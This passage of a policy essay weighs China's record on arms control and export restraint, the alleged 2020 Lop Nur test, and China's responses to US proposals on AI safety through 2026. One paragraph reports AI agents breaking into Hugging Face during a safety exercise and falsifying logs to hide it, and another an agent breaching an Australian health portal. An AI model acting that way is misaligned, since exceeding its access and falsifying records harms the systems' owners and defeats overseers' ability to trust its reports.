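Medeiros studied the limits on China's nuclear and missile exports, which the United States put the most effort into. For his 2002 dissertation, he spent ten months in Beijing, interviewed officials and scholars, and compared two decades of negotiations over both kinds of export. His book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) covers the same subject, and he later served as a White House adviser on Asia.

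In the early 1980s China sold nuclear equipment without international safeguards and gave extensive direct help to Pakistan's weapons programme. By the early 2000s its nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. Medeiros argues that the United States played an important part in this change, but usually by speeding up shifts already under way. China joined the NPT partly because its experts had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China. Washington then pressed China to interpret the treaty strictly, offering to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear trade and threatening sanctions. In 1997 China promised not to start new nuclear trade with Iran, which went beyond what the NPT required.

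The same methods worked much less well on missiles. Few Chinese officials accepted that missiles were uniquely dangerous, or that the Missile Technology Control Regime, a suppliers' group that China had not joined, set a standard for everyone. China made narrow promises in 1988 and 1989 and broader ones under sanctions in the 1990s, then interpreted them so that many exports could continue. Its officials also linked the promises to American arms sales to Taiwan, a link the United States rejected. When the United States continued with missile defense, China went back on some of its missile commitments.

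Medeiros concludes that lasting change depended most on China accepting the rule. Pressure without that acceptance produced agreements that were hard to reach and did not hold well. The comparison between missile and nuclear exports is persuasive because the same two governments negotiated over both in the same years. But it cannot fully isolate the effect of belief, because missiles also brought in more money and influence than nuclear equipment did.

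Medeiros's finding weakens the case for McGuire's "maximum pressure", at least if the aim is an agreement that China keeps. In 2002 he already thought sanctions were losing their force, because they hurt China less and its leaders cared less about the stigma. But his finding also suggests that pressure can work, since he doubts that China would have limited its missile exports at all if the United States had not pushed.

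### Broken promises, vague promises and accusations

McGuire calls China's compliance record poor, which is about right for missile exports but too sweeping for the treaties. No international body has found China in breach of any treaty in the first table. Much more is known about some of the main disputes than about others.

| Dispute | What is known | How it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Help for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, 1980s | China gave extensive help | Harmful, but before China joined the NPT |
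| Magnets for Pakistani centrifuges, mid-1990s | A Chinese state company sold them to a plant outside safeguards | Documented sale; the legal breach and the leaders' knowledge are disputed |
| M-11 missiles and parts for Pakistan, early 1990s | The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 | Strong evidence of transfers; China denied breaking its pledge |
| Missile technology for Iran and Pakistan, later 1990s | Exports of parts and dual-use goods continued | Partly a breach, partly a loophole |
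| Activity at the Lop Nur test site, 2018 | The State Department expressed "concerns" | Suspicion |
| Explosive test, June 2020 | The United States alleges it; China denies it | Unconfirmed |

The dispute over the M-11 missile shows how a vague pledge causes trouble. The suppliers' group restricted missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China said the M-11 fell short of that range, but the missile carried about 800 kilograms and would fly farther with a lighter load, so the Americans counted it as restricted. Both governments could claim to be applying the same rule until 1994, when China accepted the American way of measuring.

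Some exports may also have gone ahead without Beijing's approval. Medeiros found that Chinese companies used old contacts in Iran and Pakistan to continue deals that the government had promised to stop, and that for years the government had little administrative capacity to control them. Whether Beijing approved an export made no difference to the buyer's neighbours, but it matters for a forecast because stronger regulations can solve weak control over exporters but not deliberate cheating by the government.

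### Did China test a bomb in 2020?

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its test ban obligations. In its 2019 compliance report, the State Department had said that China probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but had not called them a violation.

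DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The best recorded result, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. In hard rock the reduction is more like 20 to 40 times, and China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. An explosion of 400 tons would look like one of about 6 tons in salt, or 10 to 20 tons in rock. A tester also cannot be sure beforehand how well the cavity will muffle the explosion.

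The public evidence is one weak signal, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The international organisation that runs the station reported two very small events twelve seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said they were far below the yield of roughly 500 tons that the network can reliably detect, and that the data could not establish their cause.

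NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found the signal. Explosions push outwards in every direction, which produces strong compression waves, while earthquakes usually produce more sideways shaking. By that measure, the signal looked more like an explosion. But a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially at a single station, and NORSAR could not determine the exact location. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that the evidence was not "really strong" or conclusive (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). By mid-February no other government had confirmed the claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM.

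China called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own testing. Trump had announced in October 2025 that he would do so "on an equal basis" with others, so the claim was useful to Washington, but that does not make it false. American agencies may hold unpublished intelligence, and satellite pictures show that China has resumed drilling and building at its Lop Nur test site. This work does not prove that China has conducted a test, however, and the United States also runs underground experiments at its old test site.

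On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the suspicions about China. The test ban already provides a better method, the inspections that Sha and the Americans bargained over in 1996, but neither government can request an inspection yet.

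If the allegation is true, China secretly broke a ban it publicly defends, and the breach would be the best example in support of McGuire's and Dodge and Hochberg's distrust. It would still be small in military terms, because a test of under 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, but not with most of what China gave up in 1996. The published evidence makes Chinese cheating somewhat more likely but does not establish it.

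### What the accepted limits had in common

The next table marks five conditions that might explain why China agreed. Several of the entries are judgements.

| Agreement | Many members | Same rule for all | Reputation at stake | American pressure or reward | Inspectors in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes | No, it favours China | Yes | Some | Few |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
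| Test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pressure, no known reward | Only once in force |
| Missile export pledges | No | No | Some | Strong | No |
| Iran nuclear pledge | No | No | Some | Strong | No |
| Non-targeting | No | Yes | Little | A summit | No |
| Russian launch notice | No | Yes | Little | None | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | Yes | Some | None | No |

No condition was present in every case. The two treaties that restricted China's own weapons both had many members and equal rules, and staying out would have hurt China's reputation. China made its unilateral promises to the United States under strong pressure, and its compliance was worst on the missile pledges among them. Less intrusive verification helped in most cases but was not essential, since China has admitted inspectors to its chemical plants since the 1990s. However, those inspections do not reveal where its missiles are, and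 chemical weapons mattered little to China because it already had nuclear ones.

China refused the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 even though it met the first three conditions, so those conditions are not enough. China had not yet tested a bomb then. By 1996 it had a working deterrent, and a ban on further tests threatened it much less. Having a capability it considered sufficient may have mattered as much as anything in the table.

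Twelve cases are too few to settle this, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations never occurred. The conditions also tend to occur together, because treaties with many members usually have equal rules and embarrass countries that stay out. Nor are the cases independent, since the same few officials handled several of them. China agreed to both of the treaties that seriously limited its own weapons between 1993 and 1996, under Jiang Zemin, when it was far weaker and still repairing its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Xi has not yet accepted a comparable limit.

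## How China has answered proposals on AI

The United States does not appear to have formally offered China a reciprocal limit on frontier AI, so Xi has not had to accept or refuse anything comparable to the test ban. He has responded to smaller proposals since 2023, and his responses help show whether China is treating AI as it treats nuclear weapons. If it is, China is likely to be slow to accept even hotlines, break off talks over unrelated disputes, and avoid anything that restricts its own forces. If not, it is likely to move faster wherever an accident could also hurt China.

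| Proposal | Who made it | China's answer | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, February 2023 | The Netherlands and South Korea | Endorsed it | Almost nothing |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Has not endorsed it | Would accept non-binding principles written in Washington |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Almost nothing |
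| Government talks on AI, Geneva, May 2024 | Biden and Xi | Attended once | A day of talks |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, September 2024 | South Korea and its co-hosts | Declined | Non-binding |
| Human control over nuclear use | United States | Not in 2023, yes in November 2024 | Gave up an option it had shown no wish to use |
| Declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Spain, as summit host | Declined, as did the United States | Non-binding |
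| Government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Accepted | Very little |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Accepted | Must disclose some accidents, once it works |
| Slower frontier development, September 2026 | American executives and employees | Neither accepted nor refused | Potentially large |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by the American account | Spoke of human control in general terms | Depends on the definitions |

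Only the call for slower development would clearly hold back Chinese AI, and it did not come from a government.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

China's position has changed most clearly on whether AI should ever decide to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised that humans would always make that decision, and they wanted Russia and China to do the same. After Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, Lawfare, an American national security publication, reported that China would not yet make that commitment. A year later, in Lima, Xi affirmed to Biden that humans should control the decision, and both governments included that statement in their published accounts of the meeting.

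Between the two summits, officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024, for the talks Biden and Xi had agreed on in California. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The two countries also co-sponsored each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly that year.

Beijing had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024, four months before the Lima meeting. It therefore made a promise about AI and nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss its own arsenal. This supports the idea that China treats AI differently from nuclear arms control, but the promise required very little of China. Nobody can inspect a command system for compliance, and Chinese leaders had shown no sign of wanting to give a machine the power to launch.

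### Three summits on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of international summits on the military use of AI. China's record at them looks erratic. China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit, in The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only about 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

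China's refusal in Seoul is the most informative of the three. The Blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi affirmed to Biden two months later, so that sentence cannot have been a lasting obstacle. China may have objected to other parts of the document, whose organisers were mostly American allies. It may also have preferred to give the promise directly to an American president. Either way, the setting seems to have mattered, which fits the view that China refused the 2020 nuclear offer because of its terms and the way it was made. The refusal in A Coruña says much less about China, because the United States also refused.

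China has itself proposed a limit on military AI. At a UN meeting in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined those weapons very narrowly. One requirement was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, a feature few commanders would want. A ban with that definition would have barely restricted the weapons China was likely to build, so the significance of China's agreement to a limit depends on how the terms are defined.

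### How the 2026 dialogue began

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement first, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it the following Tuesday, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Bessent wanted a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep the most capable models away from non-state groups. Relations were tense, as the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI company.

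Little happened in public for the next two months. In July the Foreign Ministry still said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)). On 20 September, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers this in one sentence. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He hoped to start work on protocols for runaway AI agents and for non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months").

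Xi's visit to Washington that week produced the agreement on the incident channel. Both governments announced it on 26 September, together with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Beijing was also accommodating about terminology. The Trump administration says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term. In a Foreign Ministry statement that Sina carried the same day, Beijing said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. Two days later, Guo still used the phrase "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak.

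The two governments date the start of the dialogue differently. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November and treated that meeting as the first. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in November that the two sides had confirmed the next session for the 27th, which would be the second by China's count. Public reports do not make clear whether officials met that day or what any formal session produced.

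China's choice of forum matters more than the date. Asia Society had suggested that the department each government put in charge would show how it understood the problem. Beijing chose the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States, and its Commerce Ministry announced the first session. The Foreign Ministry also speaks for the dialogue, but its arms control department does not appear to be running it. This makes China's conduct on nuclear arms control a somewhat weaker guide to the dialogue, although McGuire could reply that Xi decides anything important whichever ministry holds the meetings. Beijing's choice also puts AI in the same talks as tariffs, and probably makes it easier for China to ask for chips in return for any concessions.

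### What the incident channel would ask of each side

The leaders agreed to have a channel before they agreed how it would work. Its usefulness depends largely on what each country must report.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, expected a higher threshold, such as serious physical or economic harm. His example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

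These thresholds would have very different effects. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about this embarrassing failure at a leading American company, while Chan's might not have. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. That breach would fall outside Triolo's trigger because the portal was in neither the United States nor China.

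Even with a threshold as low as Triolo's, the Hugging Face break-in would have required an awkward disclosure from the United States in 2026, before any publicly known incident required one from China. Beijing therefore gave up little by agreeing to the channel, and it stood to learn something about American systems. That would change if Chinese AI agents started causing similar accidents, because China would then have to decide whether to tell a rival that one of its systems had failed, and perhaps how.

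A channel is also useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal is a reason to wait for a real incident before counting the September agreement as a change in Chinese practice. Triolo thinks that an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

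Even so, China has agreed to exchange warnings about AI with the United States, although it has refused to do so about missile launches. The strict version of the view that China rejects arms control implied that China would delay or refuse. That prediction was wrong about the agreement, but China may still delay or refuse to use it. McGuire expected China to accept, and in comments quoted by VOA, he said the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

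### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, the day of the three-way summit that produced the nuclear declaration, Trump and Xi also met alone. Bessent gave the fullest account of what they agreed about AI in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

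Bessent's first and last descriptions would require different things. Suppose a general orders an attack by drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies Bessent's last description because a human launched it, but it breaks his first if no human takes part in choosing the targets. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

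The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions. None of the written statements the leaders released after the talks mentioned the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Both countries' accounts included the 2024 nuclear pledge, so Beijing is more clearly committed to that narrower promise than to the broader one.

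The broader promise could constrain the PLA considerably if it meant what Bessent first said. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Waiting for human approval would slow those decisions. Liao also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but probably isn't making it. China and the United States could both accept that kind of human involvement while giving up almost nothing.

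### Has Washington ever proposed a limit?

American officials have proposed talks, warnings and exchanges of information. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is very close to the second test offer, but Bessent said only that he expected the exchange, and Beijing has not published a matching commitment. He did not mention a ceiling on training compute or a freeze.

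When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. On 19 November he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The day before, Xi had urged the same gathering to deepen cooperation on AI. Over the summer Xi had called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

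The roles were partly reversed from 2020, when an American envoy demanded limits and Chinese officials explained why they could not accept them. But Xi's requests are weak evidence that China would accept limits on AI, because he proposed no numerical limit and offered no inspections. If he expected Washington to refuse, he could praise regulation without having to accept any.

China wants the United Nations to have the central role on AI, with many countries taking part in the talks, as they did for the chemical weapons and test ban treaties. China has accepted its most serious limits in talks of that kind. The United States, which objects to "globalist" rules, is closing off such forums and favouring two-sided arrangements, in which China has mostly accepted pledges. But a UN negotiation might take years and produce nothing, which would suit any country that wanted to keep building in the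 meantime.

Trump came closest to proposing limits on 20 November, after he returned to Washington. He told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He may only have been describing the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent discussed on television the same day. His remark can't be used to forecast China's response to binding limits, because there were no written terms for China to accept or refuse.

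### The American calls to slow down

Some Americans outside government have asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

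Amodei had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. When reporters asked Guo about the executives' calls on 14 September, he replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). He seemed to be answering Amodei's argument about China more than the proposal to slow down.

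A day later he gave a fuller answer, saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released on the Monday (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He did not say whether China would slow its development if American companies slowed theirs. No leading Chinese developer seems to have replied in public.

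In June 2020, China took one day to tell Billingslea that it had no intention of coming to Vienna. Guo's answer to Amodei was much less definite, but he was also under less pressure to accept or refuse. Billingslea spoke for a government and had named a date and a place, whereas Amodei runs a company and could not bind the United States to anything. Bessent had also said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which left the decision to them.

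The reply fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's theory. If China wanted an agreement that slowed the Americans while it cheated, it could easily have encouraged the idea in September by praising Amodei and calling for an immediate pause. Chinese officials may have realised that their praise would discredit the proposal in Washington, so the reply is only modest evidence against the theory. A country that is behind also has reason to say nothing when its rival considers slowing down on its own, because it gains from the delay without having to offer anything in return.

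### Liu Chong's proposals

Liu Chong gives a more specific idea of what a Chinese counter-proposal might look like. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he suggested that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks and avoid relying on a single red line, and that American companies disclose information first.

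Both sides could agree on shared terms without giving up much, and the incident channel needs them. If Washington uses "loss of control" to mean an agent that leaves its test environment, and Beijing uses it to mean one that nobody can switch off, each could accuse the other of hiding an accident, which would be more serious than the disagreement over "super intelligence".

His objection to a single red line matters more for limits, because an equal ceiling on training compute would be one. If officials share his view, Beijing could reject the ceiling as too crude without objecting to limits as such. That would be a reasonable argument, since a fixed ceiling constrains developers less as methods improve. But several vague thresholds would be easier to evade than one clear number, so the objection would also suit a government that wanted to avoid any binding commitment.

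The demand that American companies be the first to disclose resembles China's nuclear position, which is that the country with the most warheads must act before China does, but it is far easier to meet. Fu Cong wanted the United States to scrap nearly all its warheads, while Liu wants American companies to publish information. American laboratories have already reported several incidents of AI agents getting out of control. If those reports are detailed enough to satisfy Liu, the next disclosure should come from a Chinese company. If Chinese experts ask for more instead, as Beijing has done after American nuclear reductions, the demand was probably a way to delay.

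Liu does not speak for the government, and Tong Zhao's proposals for trading limits across different weapons show how far a scholar's ideas can be from official policy. But Liu's institute is closer to the state than Zhao's, so Liu's proposals are somewhat better evidence of what officials might consider.

### Has China repeated its nuclear conduct?

China has responded to proposals on AI in some of the same ways it responded to proposals for trilateral nuclear talks. It has preferred general principles to definitions, asked for American restraint first, and avoided saying what it would limit. It has also been willing to talk in forums that set no limits, which was Fu's position on nuclear weapons in 2020.

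China has been quicker to agree to practical arrangements on AI than on nuclear weapons. Ford invited China to bilateral nuclear talks in December 2019 and never got a meeting. On AI, the two leaders agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, their officials discussed the subject in September, and the incident channel followed within a week. Shared danger could explain the difference, but so could improving relations with Washington, since China also softened its position on three-way nuclear talks during the same months. The speed alone therefore does not show that AI is a different case.

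China has also kept talking to the US despite a new dispute that might have given it a reason to stop. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Beijing had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but this time Xi met Trump as planned and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding on military AI. Xi was hosting APEC, and cancelling would have been very damaging for him, so a routine meeting of officials after the new restrictions would be better evidence that Beijing is keeping AI separate from its other disputes. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence, so the restrictions may also have hurt less than Washington intended.

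None of this shows how Beijing would answer a binding limit on AI, because American officials have not demanded negotiations on one. In 2020 they did demand negotiations on capping nuclear weapons, though they described the cap vaguely, and China refused. China's acceptance of principles and channels on AI is good evidence that it will talk about AI risks with the United States. But those agreements do not show that it is moving towards accepting a limit, and the absence of a limit does not mean that China has refused one.
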